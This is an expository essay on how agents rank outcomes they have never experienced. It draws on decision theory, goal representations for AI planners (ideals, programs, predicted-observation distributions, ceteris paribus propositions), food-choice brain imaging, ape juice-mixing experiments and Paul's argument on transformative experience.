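An agent's choices determine how the weighing relation ranks two combinations of properties only if both combinations belong to available outcomes in the same motivational state. If they never do, the agent's preferences are the same whichever way the relation ranks them.

Suppose an agent cares whether a cake is healthy, vegan or sweet, and every cake it has seen had at most one of these properties. It ranks healthy cakes above vegan ones, vegan cakes above sweet ones, and sweet cakes above those with none of the properties. Then it comes across a cake that is both sweet and vegan.

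The weighing relation ranks four combinations, and {sweet, vegan} isn't one of them. This new combination could go in any of nine places, just like a new outcome in an ordering of four outcomes. An agent that likes each property separately may still dislike them together. Many people enjoy sweet cakes and cheese-and-onion pastries without wanting a sweet cheese-and-onion pastry.

Properties still reduce the work, because once the agent has ranked one sweet vegan cake, it has ranked every other cake with the same combination of salient properties. Three properties make only eight combinations, however many cakes there are, but twenty again make more than a million, and most of them will be new to the agent.

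Missing combinations can cause a worse problem than a gap. In an example from *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, the only cars on the market are a Hummer (fast and big), a Beetle (fast and environmentally friendly), and a Hybrid (big and environmentally friendly). The agent's preferences depend on which two properties are salient.

- When speed and size are salient, it prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, so {fast} ranks above {big}.
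- When size and friendliness are salient, it prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so {big} ranks above {friendly}.
- When speed and friendliness are salient, it prefers the Hybrid to the Hummer, so {friendly} ranks above {fast}.

The weighing relation is cyclic, even though the agent's ordering of the three cars is transitive in every motivational state and both axioms hold. The cycle causes no problem as long as every car has exactly two of the properties.

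Suppose a Ferrari that is only fast, a diesel van that is only big and a Prius that is only environmentally friendly come onto the market. When all three properties are salient, the weighing relation puts the Ferrari above the van, the van above the Prius and the Prius above the Ferrari. By Szpilrajn's theorem, the agent's old ordering of three cars can be extended to all six, but no extension fits this weighing relation. To get a transitive ordering, the agent must give up one of its old comparisons or one of the axioms.

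Dietrich and List prove that this can't happen if, for every possible combination of properties from the list, some outcome already has those properties and no others from the list. The agent's preferences then guarantee a complete and transitive weighing relation. Such an agent will never meet a new combination of these properties, so the guarantee covers only agents that don't need to extend their weighing relation.

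### What additive weights can settle

An agent can rank new combinations of properties if its preferences are additive, meaning that it prefers the outcome whose salient properties have the higher total weight. In Dietrich and List's example, a person gives a weight of 2 to health care being available to everyone and 1 to its being cheap for that person. The person therefore prefers expensive universal health care to cheap health care that isn't available to everyone.

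The old ranking of the cakes implies that healthy, vegan and sweet have positive weights, in decreasing order. A sweet vegan cake must therefore beat one that is only vegan, because sweet adds a positive weight. Whether it beats a cake that is only healthy depends on whether the weights of vegan and sweet add up to more than the weight of healthy.

| Weight of healthy | Weight of vegan | Weight of sweet | Total for sweet and vegan | Better cake |
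|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Only healthy |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Sweet and vegan |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Tie |

All three sets of weights agree with everything the agent has ranked so far.

The eight possible combinations of the three properties make 28 pairs, and the old ranking covers six of them. Additivity settles 21 of the other 22, leaving only the comparison between {sweet, vegan} and {healthy}, so one more choice would complete the ranking. The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of properties. If an agent has ranked only the single properties and the outcome with none of them, additive weights allow two strict rankings of all the combinations for three properties, 14 for four and 516 for five.

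A weaker assumption is enough to rank the sweet vegan cake above the one that is only vegan. Dietrich and List call a weighing relation separable if adding the same properties to two combinations never changes which is better. {sweet} beats the empty combination, so with "vegan" added to both, {sweet, vegan} beats {vegan}. Separability follows from a stronger version of the second axiom, in which newly salient properties also make no difference when both outcomes have them. Dietrich and List don't generally defend this version, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are present.

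Philosophers disagree about whether a reason always counts the same way, regardless of which other reasons are present. Atomists hold that it does, so they can judge a new combination of familiar reasons mostly by adding them up, while holists deny it and may need to judge the combination afresh.

Decision analysts have a test for additivity. According to Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, when there are at least three attributes, preferences have an additive representation if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs an agent would make within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, how much extra rent someone would pay for a shorter commute must not depend on the size of the flat. (The result is for attributes that vary continuously, like rent, and not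 for yes-or-no properties.)

Additive models are the standard in this field. Smith and Dyer mention one with 134 attributes, which analysts used to compare 43 concepts for future US Air Force systems.

An analyst can add up the wrong numbers even when a person's preferences pass the independence test. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, from 0.2 to 1, by the square root of its length in years and by a factor for consumption. These preferences pass the test. Suppose the analyst holds consumption constant, asks about quality and length separately, puts each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and weights them equally. One year in perfect health then scores 0.57, and 25 years at a quality of 0.4 score 0.48. The person's own formula gives 1 for the single year and 2 for the 25 years, so the analyst has ranked them the wrong way round. Adding the logarithms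 of the factors gives the correct ranking.

When properties reinforce or undercut one another, a multiplicative formula may work better. Keeney gives conditions under which a utility function must be either additive or multiplicative. One is that preferences between gambles on one attribute don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. In the multiplicative case, two yes-or-no properties with separate utilities a and b have a joint utility of a + b + kab. The constant k is positive if the properties reinforce one another and negative if they undercut one another.

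Keeney's formula can change the sweet vegan cake's rank. Suppose the agent has also tried a cake that is healthy, vegan and sweet, which we assign a utility of 1, and a plain cake has a utility of 0. Lotteries show that a cake that is only healthy has a utility of 0.4, one that is only vegan 0.25, and one that is only sweet 1/7, or about 0.143. These three sum to about 0.793 rather than 1, so utility isn't additive. The formula requires that (1 + 0.4k)(1 + 0.25k)(1 + k/7) = 1 + k, which holds when k = 1. The sweet vegan cake then has a utility of about 0.429 and ranks above the healthy one, whereas adding 0.25 and 0.143 would give it 0.393 and rank it below.

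The agent could find k only because it had already tried a cake with all three properties. If it had tried only cakes with one property or none, k could have been positive, negative or zero.

### Which properties count?

Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property "selected", his word for salient. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We could say that cup colour is the only selected property and still predict the right choice.

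If the coffee comes in a blue cup, the person still prefers it to the tea when taste is salient. If only colour is salient, the first axiom implies that the person is indifferent between the two.

When several explanations fit the same choices, Dietrich and List say the observer can favour properties that make an observable difference to behaviour, use other evidence such as verbal reports or brain data, or look for the simplest explanation. Simplicity doesn't help with the cups, since each explanation uses one property. Behaviour can settle the question only once the person has chosen between coffee in a blue cup and tea in a red one, which is the kind of choice the observer wanted to predict. Asking the person would probably be enough here, but it is less reliable when people don't know what influences them.

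Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preferences. But then they could not use selected properties to explain what reasons are, and it would be unclear why attention should determine which properties are selected. This is a serious problem for a theory of reasons, but it matters less for ranking new outcomes, because an observer who knows that the person cares about taste can predict the choice without defining a reason.

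Dietrich and List treat "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as different properties, even though the same foods have both, because people may respond differently to the two labels. Schwarz points out that an outcome may then no longer determine its list of properties, even if we know which properties are selected. The rank of a new yoghurt could depend on which label the manufacturer prints.

Dietrich and List accept that the theory can fit any choice if the list of possible properties is unrestricted. An observer could define a separate property for each option in each situation, such as "this is the banana in Tuesday's basket", and then explain each choice by saying that the agent preferred the chosen option's property. Explanations of this kind would not predict any new choices.

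They answer that the observer must decide in advance which properties could plausibly matter. Once that list is fixed, some patterns of choice violate the theory's axioms. Even modest assumptions have testable consequences. For example, if no more than three properties are salient at once, the agent can't distinguish more than eight levels of preference. If the weighing relation is separable and the salient properties don't change, an agent that prefers one cake to another must still prefer it after the baker makes both vegan.

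Dietrich and List add that the classical theory has the same weakness. If we count "an apple from Monday's menu" and "an apple from Tuesday's menu" as different options, no option ever appears on two menus, and any set of choices will fit some preference relation. The classical theory therefore also needs assumptions about which options count as the same. A prediction about a new outcome can likewise be no better than the observer's list of properties.

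Schwarz's other main objection is that many reasons aren't properties of outcomes. Rain can be someone's reason for carrying an umbrella, but it rains in both the outcome where they have one and the outcome where they don't. The outcome with the umbrella is better because the person stays warm and dry, despite the slight inconvenience of holding it.

Schwarz distinguishes what an agent ultimately values, such as being dry, from facts that indicate which action will bring it about, such as that it is raining. Dietrich and List's theory covers only what the agent values. To rank an unfamiliar action, the agent also needs a world model that predicts which properties the result will have. For example, someone who has never seen an umbrella may firmly prefer being dry to being wet but have no reason to pick one up, because they don't know it would keep them dry.

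## Can a goal that is an ideal, a program or a prediction rank new outcomes?

An agent can rank new outcomes using a goal that isn't a weighted list of properties. An architect can compare a building with an ideal, a child can score a throw by the rules of a game, and a robot can compare what it expects to observe with what it wants to observe. AI planners have long used a fourth kind of goal, a statement that the agent would rather have true than false, other things being equal. Each of the four kinds lets an agent rank some new outcomes, but each leaves different outcomes unranked.

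### An ideal

One of Ngo's examples in *On Goal-Models* is the goal of creating a great cathedral. The architect has a sense of the ideal cathedral, which may include how the parts fit together. Ngo doesn't think an architect can score cathedrals by a few simple features, as an economist might score baskets of goods.

Suppose a mason suggests a window that nobody had planned. The architect can imagine the cathedral with and without it and judge which is closer to the ideal. The architect may find it much harder to score how far each of two finished cathedrals falls short of the ideal, or to say whether a 60% chance of one is better than a 40% chance of the other.

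Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal models as "local but deep". A utility function is global because it covers every state of the world, and shallow because it typically relies on features simple enough to evaluate in nearly all of them. A goal model is deep because it can represent much more of the structure of what the agent wants, and local because it works best when the agent is already close to getting it.

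Suppose an architect's ideal cathedral is defined only by a nave 40 metres high and windows over 50% of the wall. Design A has the right windows but a 35-metre nave, and design B has the right nave but windows over 40% of the wall. Raising A's nave or enlarging B's windows would bring that design closer to the ideal, but ranking A against B requires an exchange rate between height and window area. If shortfalls are measured as a share of the ideal value, A is closer, because it falls short by 12.5% and B by 20%. If a metre of height matters as much as three percentage points of window, B is closer, because its shortfall is worth 10 points and A's is worth 15.

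An architect can sometimes rank two very different cathedral designs by judging the small changes between them. If each of twenty alterations brings the cathedral closer to the ideal, the last version is better than the first. This method doesn't work if no series of improvements leads from one design to the other.

Ngo links this to Abram Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control* between two kinds of optimisation, selection and control. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates control with Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile that keeps turning towards more heat. For selection, it gives its own example of a person who looks for a target using a device that can teleport them to any point in space and back. The missile only needs a signal for which way to turn, whereas the person needs to compare places that may be far apart.

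An agent near its goal can steer by an ideal alone. Ngo suggests that a chief executive can mostly steer, keeping the company on a stable upward path. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer and has to choose a plan by its chance of success. This method ranks unfamiliar plans, but it treats all failures alike. If two plans are equally likely to succeed, they tie, even if failure leads to middle management in one and prison in the other.

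One commenter on Ngo's post thinks the student's choice still counts as control in Demski's sense, since the student will only have one career and must predict how it will go. The commenter's example of selection is a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all and lets a coach pick the best. The dispute is partly about labels, but the dancer has the advantage of being judged on actual performances, whereas the student has to judge careers that exist only in the student's world model.

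Ngo also suggests that people get their criteria for choosing between distant plans from identities such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". They then choose the goals and plans that fit these identities best, which makes selection part of a larger process of steering. This could help an ideal rank new outcomes, because someone can ask which of two unfamiliar careers better fits their self-image. But this doesn't rank the careers when both fit equally well, or when one fits "good" and the other "successful".

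Ngo thinks that asking an artist to trade one imperfect work against another may be a mistake, since great artists refuse to compromise. That seems right for an artist who can keep working, but a client who can afford only one of two designs still has to choose.

### A program

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, represent a goal as a program that scores a record of what an agent did and what happened. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. Each game had to include a scoring system and use only what was in the room. The researchers excluded unclear or unsuitable games and translated the remaining 98 by hand into a small programming language.

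An earlier version of the paper, by Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, includes code for throwing a ball from the rug into a bin. The program looks for a ball and a hexagonal bin that meet three conditions in order:

1. The player is standing on the rug and holding the ball.
2. From the next moment on, the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it.
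3. The ball is at rest inside the bin.

Suppose each such throw earns one point. The program can then score events that the game's inventor never imagined.

| What happens | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The ball knocks over a teddy bear, bounces off a laptop and lands in the bin | 1 | The conditions don't mention the ball's path |
| The ball stops on the desk, then the player shakes the desk until it rolls into the bin | 0 | The ball stopped moving before it reached the bin |
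| The player steps off the rug before throwing the ball into the bin | 0 | The player wasn't on the rug just before the throw |
| The bin tips over and traps the ball underneath | 0 or 1 | It depends on how the software tests for "inside" |

If someone takes the bin out of the room, no pair of objects can meet the conditions, so the count stays at zero. Every throw ties with every other throw and with doing nothing. A child might switch to a wastepaper basket, but the program would give no points for that, because the basket isn't a hexagonal bin. A missed throw and a game that nobody can play also get the same score.

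If a rule applies to every object of a kind, an outcome with no such objects can earn points. By the usual rules of logic, "every bin is upright" is true in a room with no bins. A game that rewards this condition would therefore reward that room, unless the software checks for this case.

A follow-up study shows how many new outcomes a program can score. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals for a game in which players launch a ball past obstacles such as portals and conveyor belts. One player gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. Players had to demonstrate only six shots per goal, but the researchers calculated scores for 36,000, one for each combination of a whole percentage of power and a whole degree of angle.

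Similar shots often had very different scores, so when the researchers modelled how people choose shots, they smoothed the scores to capture the sense that a shot was close. Without smoothing, a ball that hits the rim of the basket can score zero, just like one launched in the opposite direction. A program like this can rank a huge range of outcomes and still be a poor guide to which way to adjust the next shot.

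Programs also make it easy to build new goals from familiar parts. In the bedroom games, Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct structures, ignoring which objects they involved. One example is "the object is moving and the player isn't holding it". The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once. People also used common sense about physics. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody invented a game of stacking balls.

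The researchers then built a game generator. It scores each candidate's fitness as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the rules contradict themselves and whether any participant had ever done what the game requires. It learned the weights by comparing the 98 human games with 100,352 corrupted copies, each made by replacing a random piece of a game with random code. An evolutionary search changed and recombined games and kept the fittest in each of 2,000 categories. The human games fell into only 47 of these categories, so most of the generated games were of kinds that no participant had invented.

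Another 100 people rated a sample of games on seven five-point scales without knowing where each game came from. Davidson and colleagues report these averages for four of the scales:

| Rating | Human games | Generated, same categories | Generated, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

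The human games and the generated games from the same categories did not differ statistically significantly on any of the seven scales. Games from new categories were significantly harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. The gap may be larger than the one in the table, because the researchers originally sampled 40 new-category games and left out the ten with the lowest fitness scores.

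Still, in the new categories, games with higher fitness scores got higher ratings for being understandable, fun to play and human-like. The generator, which had learned from 98 games, could therefore rank unfamiliar kinds of games in a way that partly matched people's judgements, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

Some goals are difficult to write as programs. Davidson and colleagues give the example "I want to do well in school" and suggest that a probability distribution over several programs might represent such a goal better than a single program. But those programs could give different rankings to a new outcome, such as getting top marks in a much easier course.

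### A prediction

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed within predictive processing. It represents a goal as a probability distribution over observations, with higher probabilities for the observations the agent wants. The agent favours plans whose expected observations are close to this distribution. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

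D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(o) ln[Q(o) / P(o)]

Here Q(o) is the probability that the agent will observe o if it follows the plan, P(o) is the probability of o in the preferred distribution, and the sum runs over all possible observations. A lower divergence is better, and zero is a perfect match. (The full theory also penalises plans that lead to ambiguous observations. The example below has no ambiguity.)

Suppose the drinks robot's preferred distribution gives a full cup a probability of 0.9 and an empty cup 0.1. If a plan has a 50% chance of a full cup, its divergence from that distribution is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511. The robot can rank other plans by calculating their divergences in the same way.

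| Chance of a full cup | Divergence from the preferred distribution |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.303 |
| 50% | 0.511 |
| 80% | 0.044 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 0.105 |

The robot prefers an 80% chance of a full cup to a guaranteed one, because 80% is closer to the distribution it is trying to match. If it treated ln P(o) as a utility and maximised the expected value, it would choose the guaranteed cup. Minimising divergence instead maximises that expected value plus a bonus for unpredictable results. A designer can make the bonus matter less by choosing a more extreme distribution. If the preferred probability of a full cup is 0.999, the guaranteed cup has a divergence of 0.001 and a 90% chance of a full cup has a divergence of 0.367.

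Now suppose the robot might break the cup. If its distribution covers only full and empty cups, it has no P(o) for a broken one and can't calculate the divergence. If the distribution gives a broken cup a probability of zero, any plan with even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the cup has infinite divergence, so all such plans tie for last place.

The robot could add a probability for broken cups by scaling down the other two probabilities. A full cup would still be nine times as probable as an empty one, whether a broken cup had a probability of 0.01 or 0.5, so the old numbers don't determine the new one, as with the utility of decaf.

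A distribution defined by a formula can assign probabilities to new observations. For example, the robot's preferred coffee temperature could follow a bell curve with a mean of 65 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. The robot can then rank a cup at 60 °C above one at 75 °C, even if it has never served coffee at either temperature. The formula also ranks coffee at −20 °C above coffee at −30 °C, though the designer probably didn't intend it to cover such temperatures.

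A commenter on Ngo's post describes a simpler way to use predictions, the decision transformer. It uses a model trained to predict players' actions in recorded games, such as Atari games. To play, the agent predicts what the player would do next, given that the player eventually wins, and takes that action. The commenter points out that this agent has no utility function and may be unable to report how likely it is to win.

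It also doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to a win. Suppose players in the records made a cautious move in 90% of games and won half of them, and made a bold move in the other 10% and won 90% of them. Cautious moves then account for 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09), or 83%, of the wins. A model that has learned these frequencies will usually play the cautious move when asked for a win, even though the bold one wins more often. If we ask for an outcome that never appears in the records, there are no move frequencies to learn for it, so the choice depends on how the model generalises.

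### A proposition, other things being equal

A hungry monkey might have the success-or-failure goal "has bananas". Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out that the monkey shouldn't prefer every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them. It might get the bananas but slip on a peel on the way, or fail to get any and win the lottery ten years later.

They propose a weaker definition, under which a proposition is a goal if making it true, while everything else stays the same, never makes the outcome worse. The monkey can apply this in new circumstances. On its first boat trip, it can rank being on the boat with bananas at least as high as being on the same boat without them. But it can't use the goal to rank being on the boat with bananas against being on land without any, because those outcomes differ in more than the bananas.

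With several goals, one outcome ranks at least as high as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and everything else is the same. Suppose the monkey also wants to stay dry. Being dry with bananas is best, and being wet without them is worst. The goals don't determine how the other two outcomes, being wet with bananas and being dry without them, rank against each other.

The share of open pairs grows quickly with the number of goals, even when all other circumstances are the same.

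| Goals | Possible combinations | Pairs of combinations | Ranked | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 465,751 |

With ten goals, only 11% of pairs are ranked. Additive weights can rank many of the others, but Wellman and Doyle object that assigning each goal a fixed amount of utility assumes far more than people ordinarily mean by a goal. They also prove that when every combination of attributes is possible, their rule gives exactly the comparisons shared by all preference orderings that fit the goals. So an agent needs more information about its preferences to rank a pair that the rule leaves unranked, because further reasoning about the same goals can't rank it.

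What counts as a goal can also depend on how the agent describes outcomes. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes wearing one otherwise. If the description lists "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" as separate attributes, wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because it makes some outcomes worse.

Wearing a raincoat becomes a goal if "out in the rain" is replaced with two other attributes, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". When the person isn't in the rain, putting on the coat changes both of these attributes, so other things are no longer equal and the definition doesn't apply. The only comparisons left are in the rain, where the coat is an improvement. Someone who relies on this description could wrongly conclude that they want to wear a raincoat in the desert.

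Wellman and Doyle's remedies include stating a more fundamental goal, such as "I am dry", and limiting the original goal to the situations where it holds, as in "wear a raincoat when out in the rain".

Planners often split a goal into parts and pursue each part separately, and Wellman and Doyle show that this can go wrong. Someone may want to take two drugs together because each counteracts the other's side effects, but be worse off with either one alone than with neither. Taking both drugs is then a goal, but taking the first drug isn't. A planner that treats taking the first drug as a goal could rank having only that drug above having neither.

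### How far does each form reach?

Suppose the drinks robot has only ever handled cups, and someone hands it a flask of hot coffee. Whether and how it can rank outcomes involving the flask differs with each form of goal.

| The robot's goal | What it can work out about the flask | What it can't work out |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal: a full cup of hot coffee on the desk | Moving the flask onto the desk is an improvement | Whether the flask is better than a lukewarm cup |
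| A program: one point for each full cup on the desk | The flask scores 0, the same as an empty desk | Nothing, since it can score any desk |
| A distribution: 0.9 for a full cup, 0.1 for an empty one | Nothing, until the flask has a probability | Where the flask ranks |
| A proposition: "there is coffee on the desk" | The flask is at least as good full as empty | Whether the flask is better than a cup |

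The program covers the most outcomes, but here the only result is that the robot confidently scores the flask zero. The other three don't settle how a flask compares with a cup, so the robot can at least notice that it should ask someone.

An agent can also use more than one form of goal. Ngo's rocket must select a target before it can steer towards it. The drinks robot could likewise use a program to decide which desk to serve first, then use an ideal to guide it as it fills the cup.

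## Do people and apes rank outcomes they have never experienced?

People and apes can rank new outcomes made of familiar parts. In experiments, people chose between foods they had never tasted, and an orangutan and two chimpanzees chose between familiar juices and new mixes. Every outcome in these experiments had familiar parts. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't value some experiences until they have had them.

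### Tea jelly and beetroot custard

*To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* (Zhang and Coppin, 2018) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists asked people in a brain scanner to choose between new foods. Each of the 13 foods combined two familiar ones; they included tea jelly, beetroot custard and pesto with Nutella. The 19 participants could look at the foods but not taste or smell them. They made 78 choices, which is also the number of possible pairs. To give them a reason to choose carefully, the researchers had them agree to eat the food they picked in one randomly selected choice.

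After the scan, the participants, who hadn't eaten for five hours, took part in an auction to reveal how much each food was worth to them. The researchers found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, had tracked the value of the food each person chose. The same region tracks value when people choose between familiar things.

To find out how people arrived at these values, the researchers used repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. Participants learned to associate abstract shapes with foods, then saw the shapes in the scanner and imagined the foods. If imagining tea jelly involves recalling tea, the brain should respond less to tea jelly right after the person imagines tea than right after they imagine avocado.

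It did respond less, in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. In the prefrontal cortex, the response to tea was also weaker just after jelly, although the person had never eaten the two together. The researchers concluded that people had recalled tea and jelly at the same time to work out what tea jelly would be like, and that this had linked the two memories. The evidence is indirect, because a scanner can't record individual neurons.

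Another 19 people tasted each new food once and then did the same training and tasks. Their brains showed weaker signs of combining memories, although one comparison fell just short of statistical significance. In the first group, these signs faded during the session, even though those people still hadn't tasted the foods. This suggests people build a value for a new outcome when they first need one and can later reuse it.

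On average, people who had tasted the foods used in the imagination task valued them about as highly as people who had only imagined them, so the imagined values were probably fairly accurate. But the experiment didn't test whether each person predicted their own enjoyment correctly.

Zhang and Coppin point out that we don't know which kind of memory people combine. Someone might recall the last time they ate a mousse and how they liked it, or use general knowledge, such as how much sugar a mousse contains. Using general knowledge this way is close to ranking outcomes by their properties.

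People can also come to value something through association alone. In another experiment that Zhang and Coppin describe, participants first saw neutral images in pairs, then learned that one image from each pair came with some amount of money. When they later chose between the other images, which had never come with money, they favoured those whose partners had been worth more. They had extended their preferences to new options, but nothing about the images themselves justified the ranking.

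### Juice for an orangutan

In *Affective forecasting in an orangutan* (2016), Sauciuc, Persson and colleagues tested whether an ape could predict how much it would like a new drink. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson had proposed that only humans can make such predictions and that other animals have to learn by trial and error.

The orangutan, a 21-year-old male called Naong, first became familiar with cherry juice, rhubarb juice, lemon juice and diluted cider vinegar. These four ingredients make six mixes of two, and pairing each mix with each ingredient gives 24 choices. Naong faced each choice four times, for 96 trials. In the first 48, an experimenter mixed two ingredients in front of him and he chose between the mix and a single ingredient. In the other 48, the experimenter hid the ingredients before mixing them, so he had to remember which was where.

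Naong made the same choice both times in 21 of the 24 cases. An animal that was guessing would often choose differently the second time. Ten people who did the same task were consistent in 17 to 22 cases.

Naong could have chosen consistently by following some rule other than predicting tastes, so the researchers checked several alternatives. He didn't significantly favour the mixes, which were newer and twice as large as the single juices. When they swapped the colours of the sweet and sour ingredients, he still preferred the sweet ones. Finally, they gave him all ten drinks ready-mixed and in new colours, and let him sample each pair before choosing. His preferences after tasting correlated well with his earlier choices (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

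### Juice for two chimpanzees

Sauciuc and Persson (2020), in *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations*, repeated the test with chimpanzees. Three of the five candidates didn't pass the first stage, which required stable preferences among four juices. The other two were a male, Tjobbe, and a female, Maria Magdalena, who took the test twice with different juices. Each test had 48 trials, two for each of the 24 choices, and the mix was now the same size as the single juice.

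The researchers used each animal's ranking of the ingredients to predict its choices. The favourite ingredient scored 4, the least preferred scored 1, and a mix scored the average of its two ingredients. Tjobbe's favourite was pomegranate (4), followed by pineapple (3), grapefruit (2) and lemon (1). A mix of pomegranate and lemon scored 2.5, so they predicted he would choose it over grapefruit but not over pineapple.

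Most of the predictions don't depend on the exact scores. If a mix is always better than its worse ingredient and worse than its better one, the ranking of the ingredients is enough to predict 20 of the 24 choices. The other four compare a mix with an ingredient that ranks between the two in the mix. Averaging the scores predicts a preference in two of these and a tie in the other two.

Sauciuc and Persson paid special attention to the two choices that the averages settle, because they can distinguish averaging from simpler strategies. A chimpanzee that compares only the best ingredient on each side, and picks the side where it is unmixed if both contain it, would agree with the averages in 21 of the 22 choices that aren't ties. It would differ only by picking pomegranate with lemon over pineapple. A chimpanzee that tries only to avoid lemon could also differ just once, by picking grapefruit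 over pomegranate with lemon. Each animal faced these two choices twice per test.

| Subject | All choices that matched the prediction | Key choices that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 85% on average (77% to 94%) | 25 of 40 |
| Naong, orangutan (first 48 trials) | 94% | 4 of 4 |
| Tjobbe, chimpanzee | 88% | 4 of 4 |
| Maria Magdalena, chimpanzee | 85% and 79% | 4 of 8 |

Naong and Tjobbe matched the averages in all four key choices, which neither simple strategy would do. A subject that guessed would match all four about once in 16 attempts. Maria Magdalena matched half, as either simple strategy would. But she may still have been predicting tastes. Averaging ranks assumes that the gaps between neighbouring ingredients are equal, and the ranking doesn't show whether they are. An animal that hates lemon could be right to prefer grapefruit to pomegranate with lemon.

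There is good evidence that the chimpanzees didn't learn the values of the mixes slowly, by trial and error. They matched the predictions 82% of the time on average on their first encounter with each of the 24 choices and 88% on the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their early errors weren't concentrated at the start either. But the 24 first encounters weren't all equally new. Each mix appeared four times in the first round, so a chimpanzee that chose it once knew its taste the next time. Only the first appearance of each of the six mixes was certain to involve an unknown drink.

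Sauciuc and Persson reply that the trials came in quick succession and in random order, which made the mixes hard to learn. In a pilot test, a person who sampled the mixes to learn them needed all 48 trials.

The results show that at least some apes can use the values of familiar ingredients to rank new mixes. They don't show that apes imagine the taste as people do, and Sauciuc and Persson describe the ability only as similar to the human one. An ape might instead have learned a general rule about mixing from eating different foods together. Either method requires an animal to know the ingredients, so neither would help it rank a juice unlike any it had tasted.

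### Paul's argument

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. To choose by expected utility, they need at least an approximate utility for each outcome. If that utility depends on what an experience is like, and nobody can know this without having the experience, people have no rational way to assign it.

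Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative. The standard example is Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the physical facts about colour, but she has never seen red. Paul argues that Mary can't know whether seeing red will be joyful or frightening, or how intense it will be, because nothing she has experienced is similar enough to base a prediction on.

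According to Paul, people without children are in the same position. Looking after a niece or nephew teaches them how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of their own. The argument applies equally to people who decide against having children because they expect to dislike it.

Paul doesn't claim that every new outcome is like this. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can compare the dishes with steak and seafood they have eaten before, much as the people in the scanner could draw on their memories of tea and jelly. But someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, or anything like it has no similar taste to compare it with.

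Rules for choosing without probabilities don't solve the problem. One such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but it also requires utilities. Calling the possible outcomes "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" doesn't provide those utilities, since the person doesn't know how delicious or disgusting Vegemite could be.

Paul accepts that people can choose on other grounds. Someone might try Vegemite for fun, or have a child because they want an heir. People could also rely on studies of whether parents are happier than others, but Paul finds this strange. Suppose Anne has always thought that having a child would make her miserable, but she has one anyway because research shows that most parents are better off. Her own feelings would play no part in one of the biggest decisions of her life.

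Paul's argument assumes that people work out their preferences from their utilities. Many decision theorists think that preferences come first and that utilities only represent them. Pettigrew points out in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that the argument doesn't affect this view, since a person who prefers marmalade to Vegemite doesn't need to justify that preference with utilities. But the view doesn't help someone who hasn't yet formed a preference decide what to prefer.

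### Uncertainty about one's own utilities

Pettigrew's main reply is that people can treat their own utilities as one more thing they are uncertain about. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can weigh the chances that they would love it, like it or hate it, just as they might weigh the chance of rain before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, considers a person who is thinking of adopting a child and is sure that their application would succeed. They learn that 10% of parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60% give it 3, and 30% give it −12. If they use these percentages as the probabilities for their own utility, the expected utility of adopting is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If remaining childless has a utility of 0, they should not apply.

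The person can do this calculation without knowing what parenthood is like. But they have to put other people's answers on the same scale as their own utilities, which is difficult if one parent calls "wonderful" what another would call "fairly nice".

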